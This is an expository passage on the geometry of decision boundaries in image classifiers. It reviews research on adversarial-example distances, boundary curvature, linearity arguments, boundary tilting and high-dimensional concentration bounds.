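The boundary distance describes only the nearest crossing. Paiton and colleagues also measured how far the boundary is in other directions. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and compared standard and adversarially trained versions of two convolutional networks with skip connections, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16.

For each image, their search first looks for the shortest change that flips the class. It minimises

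1 / *L* + *κ* × (length of the change),

where *L* is the cross-entropy loss for the correct class and *κ* sets how heavily length counts. Raising the loss makes the first term smaller, so the search favours changes that are both harmful and short. The altered image must stay within the valid pixel range. The search then runs again with the added condition that the new change be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Without this condition it would keep finding slight variations of the first change. The team stopped at 50 directions, which the search found for every image.

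The paper's appendix gives each network's accuracy after changes of fixed L2 length along the first ten directions. Each figure is the network's test accuracy multiplied by the share of the 100 images that keep their class. Dividing by the test accuracy gives that share, and the remaining images are those that change class. Their number is shown here for the two ResNet-50 networks.

| L2 length | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
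|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

The median boundary distance is between 0.1 and 0.25 for the standard network and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, a change of length 0.25 would alter each by 0.0045, just over one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Even along the tenth direction, a change of that length flips 89 of the 100 images.

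Paiton and colleagues also checked whether the boundary was far away between these directions. For each image, they drew 100 random mixtures of the directions and used binary search to find the boundary along each mixture. They repeated this for subspaces of increasing size, up to all 50 directions. The distances grew smoothly and more slowly than the number of directions, with most of the growth in the first few. For one image, the average distance across the 50-direction subspace was only 0.093. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much farther away between the directions.

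The boundary must bend, because a linear classifier could not produce fifty close directions. With ten classes, a linear classifier has at most nine flat boundaries between an image's own class and the others. Leaving pixel limits aside, the search would use up one independent direction for each boundary, and any further perpendicular direction would run parallel to all of them and never cross one.

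The changes became visible at about the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, and only beyond the 50th for the standard one. The length of a change did not reliably predict how visible it was. A ship altered by a change of length 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse altered by one of length 1.2 was still clearly a horse.

Training method affected the distance to the boundary far more than network design did. The two standard networks had similar distances although their accuracy differed. Among the adversarially trained networks, the WideResNet had a larger distance, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between training methods. Both designs are residual convolutional networks, so the comparison does not cover vision transformers.

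The MNIST results are less clear-cut than the team's phrase "largely consistent" implies. A change of length 2 cut the standard network's accuracy from 98.59% to 1.77% along the first direction, but only to 93.55% along the tenth. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Most pixels in a digit are already at or near the limits of the valid range, so many directions leave that range before they reach the boundary. The evidence for large subspaces in which the boundary is close therefore comes mainly from small colour photographs.

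The search has limits on CIFAR-10 as well. It is greedy, fixing each direction before looking for the next, so the boundary might be closer along another set of 50 directions. Every distance it finds is an upper bound. The averages over random mixtures are probably too low because they leave out crossings beyond the valid pixel range. The 50 directions are under 2% of the 3,072 available, and the boundary is probably much farther away in most of the others.

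### Isolated pockets and sharp protrusions

Paiton and colleagues argue that their measurements contradict two earlier explanations of adversarial inputs. One, which they attribute to Szegedy's team, is that such inputs lie in small, isolated pockets of the wrong class scattered among correctly classified images. The other, which they trace to a 2019 paper by Yu and others, is that the boundary has sharp protrusions that happen to reach the images.

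If thin spikes or pockets were the whole explanation, small turns away from the direction of the nearest crossing should often make the distance to the boundary jump. On CIFAR-10, the distance mostly grew smoothly across as many as 50 dimensions, which is hard to reconcile with a thin spike. The evidence against pockets is weaker. Binary search finds where the class changes but not how far the region on the other side extends, so a wide, shallow pocket would give the same result.

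*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) tested whether each class occupies one connected region. The method draws a straight line between two inputs that the network assigns to the same class. If the line leaves the class's region, the method moves the midpoint back into the region by the shortest change it can find, then repeats the process on the lines from the new midpoint to each input. The researchers tested it on 1,000 pairs of ordinary ImageNet photographs, 1,000 pairs in which one photograph had been altered so that the network assigned it to the class, and 1,000 pairs in which one input was random noise altered in the same way. For every pair, the method found a path between the two inputs that stayed inside the class's region.

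Adversarial inputs in that network therefore appear to lie in the same region as ordinary members of the class they imitate. The team checked each path only at sampled points, so they could have missed a very narrow gap. The regions also have complicated shapes. A random blend of two images from one region stayed inside it about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more usually did not.

Paiton and colleagues also counted which classes lay on the other side of the boundary. In the ResNet-50, adversarial training spread the nearby crossings more evenly over the other classes for eight of the ten original classes, all except bird and ship. In the WideResNet, it did so for only six, so the effect may depend on the network.

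### How the boundary bends

Curvature measures how sharply a surface bends. A circle of radius *R* has a curvature of 1/*R*, and a straight line has a curvature of zero. A boundary in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the surface. Paiton and colleagues treat a curvature as positive where the boundary bends towards the image, like the inside of a bowl, and negative where it bends away.

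Curvature matters most for changes that do not head straight for the nearest crossing. Suppose the nearest crossing is at distance *d* and the boundary is part of a circle of radius *R* that curves around the image. Moving sideways, at right angles to the shortest path, reaches the boundary after

√(2*dR* − *d*<sup>2</sup>).

If *R* is five times *d*, this equals 3*d*. If the boundary is flat or bends away, moving sideways never reaches it.

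In a ReLU network, the boundary bends only where its flat pieces meet. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) measures this bending by the angle between neighbouring pieces, and notes that the steepness of the network's output alone does not determine the angle. The boundary of the small network from the earlier sections turns by 26.6 degrees at (0.25, −0.25). It bends away from inputs in class A and around those in class B, so the sign of the curvature depends on which side it is viewed from. Paiton and colleagues avoided the corners by replacing ReLU with ELU, a smoother activation function, which had little effect on accuracy.

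Fawzi and colleagues computed the principal curvatures of the decision boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two older convolutional networks. Most were close to zero, so the boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few. Many of the curved directions were the same from image to image. The team identified 200 shared directions using 100 training images, and the boundary was also strongly curved along the leading ones near other images. Adversarial changes tend to follow these curved directions. In the smaller network, the shortest adversarial changes had 64% of their length within the 200-dimensional subspace, compared with 25% for random noise and 10% for the difference between two images.

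Shared curvature can also explain why a single change, added to many different images, makes a network misclassify most of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, prove a result for boundaries that curve around the images in *m* shared directions. If each image is at distance 1 from the boundary and the curvature is at least *κ* throughout the shared subspace, one change of length

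√(2 ln(2/*δ*) / *m*) / *κ* + 1/√*κ*

flips all but a share *δ* of the images. With 100 shared directions and a curvature of 1/4, a change of length 3 is enough to flip 90% of them. The theorem needs the boundary to stay inside a circle of the right radius over some distance, which is a stronger condition than curvature at a single point.

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature near 50 images, at the points where the first ten directions cross it. The curvature was larger in these directions than in random ones, which agrees with the 2017 results, and larger at crossings close to an image than at crossings between two test images. Every point had both positive and negative curvatures, but in the standard networks the average tended to be negative. A boundary can bulge toward an image at several nearby points, bending away from it at each one, and still surround it on many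 sides.

Fawzi and colleagues also reported a bias towards negative curvature, though the signs in their text conflict with those in one of their tables. Their work is therefore stronger evidence of an imbalance between positive and negative curvature than of which sign dominates.

Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially close to the images, partly because it also moved the boundary farther away. At the boundary point nearest an image, a distance *d* away, positive curvature cannot exceed 1/*d*, because the boundary would otherwise curve in closer than that point. The limit is 10 at a distance of 0.1 and 1.25 at a distance of 0.8. Negative curvature has no such limit. The measurements do not show that flattening the boundary would by itself increase the distance.

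Paiton and colleagues also dispute the formulas in earlier curvature studies. They tested them on spheres, where every principal curvature should be 1/*R*. The formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis gave large errors, and a 2016 formula by Poole and others gave smaller ones. The smaller errors are exactly what would result from averaging one extra curvature of zero with the correct values, which hardly matters when there are thousands of directions. The thesis formula differs only in not first scaling the gradient to length 1. If the original software did scale it, the older measurements may be sound, as Paiton and colleagues acknowledge.

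### The distance shrinks during training

Mickisch and colleagues found that after the first epoch, training moved the boundary closer to the training images, though one might expect the opposite. They trained a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and used DeepFool to estimate the boundary distance for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images after each of 40 epochs.

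Before training, the boundary was very close to the images. The average distance rose sharply during the first epoch, then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later. It kept falling even when accuracy was barely changing. On average, the boundary was about as close to the training images as to test images the network had never seen.

The decline in measured distance is unlikely to come from DeepFool getting worse as the networks grew more confident, because a weaker search makes distances look longer.

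Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the loss, which penalises errors heavily, moves the boundary towards these images. Once the boundary passes one of them, the image is classified correctly but still lies very close to the boundary, which lowers the average distance for correctly classified images. This cannot be the full explanation, because distances also fell more generally among correctly classified images.

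The team considered whether the networks were too small or were overfitting. Overfitting is a poor explanation because the distance fell while test error was still improving. Network size is also a poor explanation because the same designs kept a much larger distance when half of each minibatch consisted of adversarial images. On MNIST, the average L2 distance with this method was nearly twice that from standard training. The paper announces experiments on CIFAR-10 but gives results only for the two greyscale datasets, so the decline is less well documented for colour photographs.

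### How much boundary lies near the images

Two images can be equally far from the boundary but have different amounts of boundary surface nearby, because the boundary may approach one at a single point and fold back and forth around the other many times. Burfitt and colleagues estimated this amount, which they call boundary volume. They drew 100,000 random points from small cubes around the training images and counted how many had a boundary crossing within a distance *ε*, usually 0.002 or 0.003. The points within *ε* of a surface form a layer of thickness 2*ε*, so for small *ε* their share is proportional to the area of the surface.

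Researchers trained ten networks at each of several dropout rates from 0 to 0.5. Dropout switches off a random share of a layer's units at each training step. In convolutional networks, the amount of boundary near the training images was usually smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it was smallest at rates of 0.2 to 0.3, and accuracy levelled off between 0.3 and 0.5. The amount of boundary around points where the predicted class changes along a line between two training images generally rose as the dropout rate increased. So the more accurate networks tended to have less boundary near the training images, but their boundaries were not simpler everywhere.

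Networks without convolutional layers showed no consistent pattern. On MNIST, whether the boundary between the classes grew or shrank with more dropout depended on whether the network was trained with SGD or Adam. A small boundary volume is therefore not a general sign of an accurate network.

Having less boundary near an image also does not imply that the closest boundary is far away. The cubes extended 0.2 from each image in most experiments, more than six times the usual attack limit for CIFAR-10, so a network could have much less boundary inside a cube and still have some right next to the image. This may be why better accuracy went with less nearby boundary in these experiments but made little difference to the distances that Paiton and colleagues measured.

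### The gap between the classes

If a photograph of a cat and one of a dog were almost identical, any boundary between them would have to be close to both. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether images of different classes are ever this close. For each training and test image, they used an exact search to find the nearest training image of a different class, measured by L-infinity distance.

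The smallest gap between training images of different classes was 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10. Between test and training images of different classes, the smallest gaps were 0.812 and 0.220. Burfitt and colleagues later obtained almost the same values, 0.737 and 0.22, and found that the closest digits of different classes were a 1 and a 7.

In CIFAR-10, a boundary halfway between the two closest images from different classes would be 0.106 from each, or 27 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. But the boundary of a standard network can come within 8 steps of every test image it classifies correctly. In MNIST, the halfway distance is about 0.37, and one network is provably robust to changes of up to 0.3 on most test images.

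These gaps use L-infinity length, so they cannot be compared directly with the L2 distances in the table above.

Yang and colleagues prove that a gap between classes is enough for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose the gap is 2*r* and the classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An input altered by less than *r* is still within *r* of its original image, which belongs to the correct class. Every other class is more than 2*r* − *r* = *r* away, so the nearest class is still the correct one.

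The proof assumes knowledge of every possible member of each class, but the measurements cover only the images in the collections, and a larger collection could contain a closer pair. Some collections also include identical images with different labels, which no classifier could get both right. The team found three such pairs in a subset of ImageNet, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and left them out of the measurement. CIFAR-10 and MNIST needed no such exclusions.

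To test whether an ordinary network could have such a boundary, Yang and colleagues used a form of adversarial training to train one on the test images as well. On CIFAR-10, it classified 100.00% of the test images correctly, and 99.99% after attacks with a limit of 0.031. This indicates that a standard design can keep its boundary at least 0.031 from nearly all of the images at once, although a stronger attack might find errors within that distance. The results don't measure accuracy on new images, because the network had already seen the test set.

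The gap between the classes therefore leaves room for a much more distant boundary, so overlapping classes cannot explain why standard training puts the boundary so close to these images. Finding a better boundary from the training images alone is harder. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of classification problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an algorithm can always learn a linear classifier with perfect test accuracy. The paper uses these problems to argue that meeting both conditions does not guarantee that a robust classifier can be learned from the data.

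## Judge how much comes from the number of inputs

An attacker who can change each pixel only slightly can still change thousands of them at once. The large number of inputs explains well why a computed change flips a decision when random noise of the same size does not. It explains less well why the boundary is so close to ordinary inputs, because classifiers with the same number of inputs can have boundaries at very different distances.

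### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear score, *w · x* + *b*. As in the gradient-sign step, the most harmful change within an L-infinity limit of *ε* moves every number by *ε*, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the score then moves by

*ε m n*.

The limit on each change stays the same as inputs are added, but the total effect grows with *n*.

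Take a linear score on a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and changes of 8/255. If every change has the harmful sign, the score moves by

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

The first figure is √3,072, or about 55, times the second, although both changes have the same L2 and L-infinity lengths.

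Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial inputs arise because deep networks behave too much like linear functions, not because they are extremely non-linear, as earlier researchers had guessed. Designers choose units such as ReLU because nearly linear behaviour makes networks easier to train, but it also lets small changes to many inputs add up. Changing every pixel of a photograph by about one step on the 8-bit scale was enough to change the class assigned by GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier.

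Their simplest test used logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% after a gradient-sign step of 0.25. The table gives results for this step on other classifiers. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so a maxout network, like a ReLU network, is made of linear pieces. An RBF (radial basis function) unit responds strongly only to inputs near one particular point.

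| Classifier | Data | Step size | Error after the step | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single softmax layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF network, the least linear of the four, made the fewest errors and assigned them almost no confidence. The linear view also predicts that adding random noise to the training images should help little, because random changes mostly cancel. Maxout networks trained with such noise still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the altered digits, depending on the kind of noise.

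The argument could also explain why one altered image fools several networks. If separately trained classifiers all learn roughly the same weights, a change that lines up with one set of weights also lines up with the others. When a maxout network and a softmax layer both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks.

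These tests show that one gradient is enough to find harmful input changes for many kinds of classifier. They are weaker evidence about invisible changes, because people can easily see a step of 0.25 on every pixel of an MNIST digit (an L2 length of 7), though they can still read the digit.

### Random and worst-case directions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much farther away the boundary is in a random direction than in the closest one. If the boundary is flat, only the part of a change that points straight at it brings the input closer. In *d* dimensions, a random change of length 1 typically has only 1/√*d* of its length in that direction, so it has to be about √*d* times longer than the shortest change that reaches the boundary. The factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet photograph.

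The result extends to an attacker who can choose the best change within a random subspace of *m* dimensions. The distance is then about

√(*d*/*m*) × *r*.

An attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest one. On ImageNet photographs, the shortest change is so small that one ten times as long may still be invisible.

The proof covers curved boundaries only if their curvature is very low. The team tested the formula on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. In random subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the input's dimensions, the measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. They did not report this test for single random directions, where the formula is less precise because some directions run almost parallel to the boundary.

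The formula explains why Sutton's team found that random changes up to five times as long as a successful attack almost never flipped the output. If a flat boundary lies at distance *r* from a CIFAR-10 image, a random change of length 5*r* crosses it only if at least a fifth of that length points toward the boundary. This is eleven times the typical share, and random changes practically never reach it. The few images whose output did flip probably had a curved boundary nearby, or a boundary much closer than the length of the attack's change.

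The factor of √*d* is the ratio of two distances to the same boundary, so it would be the same if the boundary were a hundred times farther away. It explains why testing with noise misses a close boundary, but not why the boundary is close.

### Whether more inputs bring the boundary closer

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, challenged the linear argument's apparent prediction that boundary distances shrink as images get larger. They argued that the score also grows with the number of inputs. If an image has four times as many pixels and the weights keep the same pattern and size, the harmful change moves the score four times as far, but the score is also four times as large, so the ratio between them stays the same.

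They checked this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. At each size they trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points, with some allowance for errors. Both classifiers misclassified 2.7% of the digits. Raising the error to 99% required a change of L2 length 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. Dividing these lengths by the square root of the number of pixels gives about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

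Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, reached a different conclusion for neural networks. In the usual random initialisation, the weights of a unit with *d* inputs have a typical size proportional to 1/√*d*. The harmful change therefore moves the unit's sum by an amount proportional to

*ε* × *d* × 1/√*d* = *ε*√*d*.

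Goodfellow's team had predicted growth in proportion to *d* because they did not account for the weights getting smaller. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the √*d* growth also holds for whole ReLU networks at initialisation, with or without convolutional layers, regardless of the number and width of the layers. The proof does not cover networks with skip connections.

The two results differ because of how the weights relate to the images. In the earlier example, the weights had size 0.01. If every pixel is 0.5 and all the weights have the same sign, the image's score is 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 15.4, and the harmful change of 0.96 is only 6% of it. If the signs are random, the typical score is √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.28, and the same change is about 3.5 times as large. With four times as many inputs, the first ratio is still 6%, while the second doubles to 7. Tanay and Griffin's classifier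 had weights that resembled the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, so its scores grew along with the harmful change, whereas a network with random weights has no such match to the images.

Training could remove the dependence on *d*, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of weights at each size. The largest images have 64 times as many inputs as the originals, so the theory predicts a summed input gradient eight times as large. After training, the gradient did grow in proportion to √*d*, and the networks for larger images were easier to attack but equally accurate.

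Copied pixels add no information. A network could average each block of copies and then classify the result as it would the original image, which would leave the L-infinity boundary distance unchanged. The networks did not learn to do this by themselves. Adding adversarial examples to the training weakened the dependence on image size, and strong enough adversarial training removed it. Accuracy barely dropped at first, but it began to fall as the last of the dependence disappeared.

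The team also trained networks on real photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, in 12 classes merged from ImageNet. With adversarial training, the full-size photographs gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness than shrunken copies, so extra inputs can help a network that uses them well. Enlarging images harmed networks with standard training because of how those networks responded to the extra inputs, and a different way of training removed the harm.

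### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin also built a case in which a linear classifier with many inputs has no adversarial examples. Every image was 100 by 100 pixels, with static in its left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gave no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel in the right half. The shortest change that crosses its boundary turns the whole right half grey, an L-infinity distance of 0.5. A linear classifier with 10,000 inputs can therefore have a boundary far from the images it classifies.

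They explain close boundaries by tilting, which can happen with only two inputs. Suppose all red dots lie at (0.2, 0.5) and all blue dots at (0.8, 0.5). A vertical boundary halfway between them is 0.3 from each dot. Rotating this line by 89 degrees about (0.5, 0.5) makes it almost horizontal. Every dot stays on the correct side because the dots don't vary in the vertical direction, but the distance from each dot to the boundary falls to 0.3 × cos 89° ≈ 0.005.

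Real data vary at least slightly in most directions, so tilting the boundary can cause some errors. Tanay and Griffin calculate how many for data that follow a bell curve in each of two directions. If the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other, rotating the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the class of only 0.2% of the points, but the typical distance to the boundary falls to less than a sixth of what it was.

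To see what makes a boundary tilt, they replaced 5% of the half-static images with pure static and compared two linear support vector machines, each with 10,000 inputs. They measured the tilt against the nearest-centroid boundary, which lies halfway between the average images of the two classes. The boundary tilted by only 3 degrees when the classifier was allowed to misclassify some training images, but by 87 degrees when it had to classify them all correctly. In the second case, barely visible, noise-like changes could flip the classifier's output.

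The same happened with handwritten 3s and 7s. The boundary tilted by 4 degrees with the strongest regularization and by 83 degrees with the weakest, and test error was lowest at a setting in between. Preprocessing could make the tilt far worse. After the digits were rescaled so that every direction had the same variance, the classifier misclassified only 1.5% of test digits, yet changes of length around 10<sup>−18</sup> flipped its output. Rounding errors caused this extreme result, because the rescaling had enlarged tiny numerical residues in directions where the digits don't vary, but it still shows that a classifier can be accurate on test data even when its boundary lies extremely close to the inputs.

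Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks overfit by tilting their boundaries in a similar, non-linear way, but their experiments cover only linear classifiers. If each classifier overfits in its own way, it is hard to explain why separate classifiers agree on the wrong class. Mickisch's team also found that boundary distances shrank while test error was still falling. A network might instead tilt its boundary towards low-variance directions that help it classify new images, which would not be overfitting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt.

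### How linear a network has to be

The strictest version of the linear explanation is that an image and its altered copy lie in the same linear region, where the gradient is exactly constant. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this by using their exact method to count the linear regions on the line between an image and a copy that a gradient-sign step had pushed into another class. They found many, which refutes the strict version.

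In one comparison of networks with standard training, the line from an input to its altered copy crossed a median of 1.36 times as many linear regions per unit of length as a line in a random direction. In networks trained to resist attacks, lines crossed up to five times fewer regions than in ordinary networks, so the more robust networks were more linear. If too much linearity were the whole problem, they should have been less linear.

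A looser version allows many regions as long as the gradient stays roughly the same in all of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the way to the altered copy and found an average error of more than 250%. For changes of the size they tested, the gradient at the image therefore poorly describes the network's slope at the altered copy.

Small changes can still add up as long as the correct class's lead generally shrinks as the input moves in the chosen direction, even if the gradient changes a great deal in other directions. Goodfellow's team traced the logits of one MNIST digit along the gradient-sign direction and found that the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes, so they were not confined to a tiny region that one step happened to hit.

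The linear estimate also works better for smaller changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and attacked them with changes of up to 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual limit of 8/255. The average size of the loss gradient predicted almost exactly how many classifications the attack could change, whatever the training method. At that scale, steep slopes at the images account for most of the vulnerability. The number of inputs only partly explains why the slopes are so steep.

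### Rare errors that are close to everything

Another group of arguments uses the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and applies to every classifier, linear or not. On a sphere of radius 1 in *n* dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√*n* in size. If we call one coordinate the height, nearly all points on a high-dimensional sphere lie close to the equator. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

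Suppose a classifier makes errors only in a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the sphere. In three dimensions, the cap starts at a height of 0.98, far from most of the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, it starts at a height of about 2.33/√3,072 = 0.042, so a typical point is only about 0.04 away from an error. A cap is the best case, because the isoperimetric inequality implies that any other set of errors of the same size is at least as close to the points of the sphere on average.

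Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this with two spheres in 500 dimensions. Points on the inner sphere (radius 1) belong to one class, and points on the outer sphere (radius 1.3) belong to the other. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it classified 20 million new points without error.

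The team still found errors with a gradient search that stayed on the sphere. A random point on the inner sphere was on average 0.18 from the nearest error they found, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Because the errors lay exactly on the sphere, they were valid members of their class, so a boundary that tilts only outside the data cannot explain them.

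The number of inputs had a large effect. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search eventually found no errors. The average distance settled at about 0.7 with 100 dimensions and at 0.18 with 500.

For any classifier that misclassifies a share *μ* of the inner sphere, Gilmer and colleagues show that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

*z*(*μ*)/√*n*,

where *z*(*μ*) is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with probability *μ*. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore little more than doubles the distance. The team trained 60 networks of three designs, and their measured distances were all close to the limit for their error rates.

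The limit disappears if the classifier makes no errors on the sphere. A boundary at radius 1.15 separates the spheres perfectly and lies 0.15 from every point. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose hidden units square their sums, and with unlimited training data it learned to separate the spheres perfectly. With a million training points, the same design got the boundary wrong along more than half of its 500 axes, but the mistakes almost always cancelled, and the network again made no errors on 20 million test points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another nearly perfect and robust classifier for this problem, based on the distances between points.

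Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a related theorem that does not start from an error rate. It applies to data on a sphere of radius 1 in *n* dimensions and makes two assumptions. The classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to the class in question, and nowhere is that class more than *V* times as dense as an even spread over the sphere. Then a random member of the class is either misclassified already or within a distance *ε* of a point that the classifier puts in another class, with probability at least

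1 − *V* √(π/8) *e*<sup>−(*n* − 1)*ε*²/2</sup>.

For 3,072 dimensions, an evenly spread class (*V* = 1) and *ε* = 0.1, at most one point in seven million is an exception. Here *ε* is measured along the surface, where two random points are typically 1.57 apart. The proof uses only the sizes of the regions, so the result holds for any design or training method.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) describes similar theorems for other shapes. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a result that, for random strings of *n* zeros and ones, changing on the order of √*n* bits can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%. For 784 bits, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, the underlying inequality gives about 33 changes, although random bits look like static rather than digits.

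### Errors in noise

Random noise fills the space of possible images evenly, though natural images may not. According to *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Ford and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial inputs are a natural consequence of the errors a classifier makes on noisy images.

Suppose we add independent bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of *σ* to every number in an image. In any one direction, the noise moves the image by a random amount with the same standard deviation, *σ*. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance *r*, a share *μ* of the noisy copies crosses it, where

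*r* = *σ z*(*μ*).

For a CIFAR-10 image and *σ* = 0.1, the noise has a typical L2 length of 5.5. If 1% of the noisy copies are misclassified, the boundary is 0.23 from the original image. For a flat boundary at a distance of 1, the classifier would have to misclassify fewer than one noisy copy in 10<sup>23</sup>, an error rate too low for any test with random noise to confirm.

For a boundary of any shape, the isoperimetric inequality still guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within *σ z*(*μ*) of an error. The guarantee doesn't cover the original image, which could be farther from an error if the boundary curves around it.

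This argument needs no assumptions about how photographs are distributed, because the researcher chooses the noise. It implies that if a network has a flat boundary and makes a measurable number of errors in moderate noise, the boundary must be close to the input. The argument links errors in noise to nearby boundaries but does not explain what causes either.

### Whether natural images meet the assumptions

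The theorems about spheres and cubes need data that spread out over the whole space. Shafahi's team also proved a version for the cube of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and it again depends on how concentrated a class is. If a class is evenly spread and the classifier assigns it at most half of the cube, at least 99.9% of its members are misclassified or within an L2 distance of 1 of another class's region. But if each of the 3,072 numbers stays within half of its range, the class occupies 2<sup>−3,072</sup> of the cube, and the theorem guarantees nothing until the distance reaches about 18.4. That distance is too large to be of practical interest, since two images of pure static are typically only 22.6 apart. The theorem is also weak for L-infinity lengths, as Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge.

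Photographs are far more concentrated than that, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this similarity increases with resolution, so larger photographs fit the assumptions even less well. Shafahi's team themselves argue that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere bound alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

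*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) cites human vision as evidence that adversarial examples are not inevitable. People make some errors on photographs, yet small changes don't seem to fool them. This evidence is suggestive but hard to test, because nobody can compute a gradient through a person's visual system to search for the worst change. The paper also describes a result by Fawzi and others that needs a weaker assumption. If a function turns lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve into images, no classifier can resist small changes to those lists. The size of the resulting changes to the images depends on the function.

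Salvatore and colleagues measured how many dimensions natural images effectively occupy. Their main measure, the participation ratio, takes the variances along the data's main axes and divides the square of their sum by the sum of their squares. If ten axes have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. For the images in one CIFAR-10 class it was about 10, and a second method gave about 20. Using 20 dimensions instead of 3,072 in the sphere formula raises the limit for a 1% error rate from 0.04 to 0.52, about half the radius. Photographs do not lie on a sphere, so this shows only how much the limit depends on the effective number of dimensions.

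The same team found that the inputs a standard network confidently assigns to one class occupy about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. They propose that this causes adversarial inputs, because a region that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250. This correlation fits their explanation, but the two measurements are not independent. The team sampled each region by starting from static and changing it until the network was 90% confident. If a tiny change is enough, the samples keep nearly all the variety of the static, so a close boundary is enough to produce a high dimension count. In their simplified model, which treats the region as an ellipsoid, a random point is still a distance of about 7 from a region that extends in every dimension. Paiton's team measured distances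 of only 0.1 to 0.25 from test images to the nearest boundary.

Gilmer and colleagues checked this more directly on MNIST by looking for a set of possible errors that contains 1% of the digits but lies as far as possible from the rest. Cutting off the digits at one end of the direction in which they vary most gave a set at an average L2 distance of 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The distant set rules out a theorem that every classifier with 1% error on MNIST must have errors as close as the network's. It doesn't prove that a network could reach 6.59, because the set does not come from a trained classifier.

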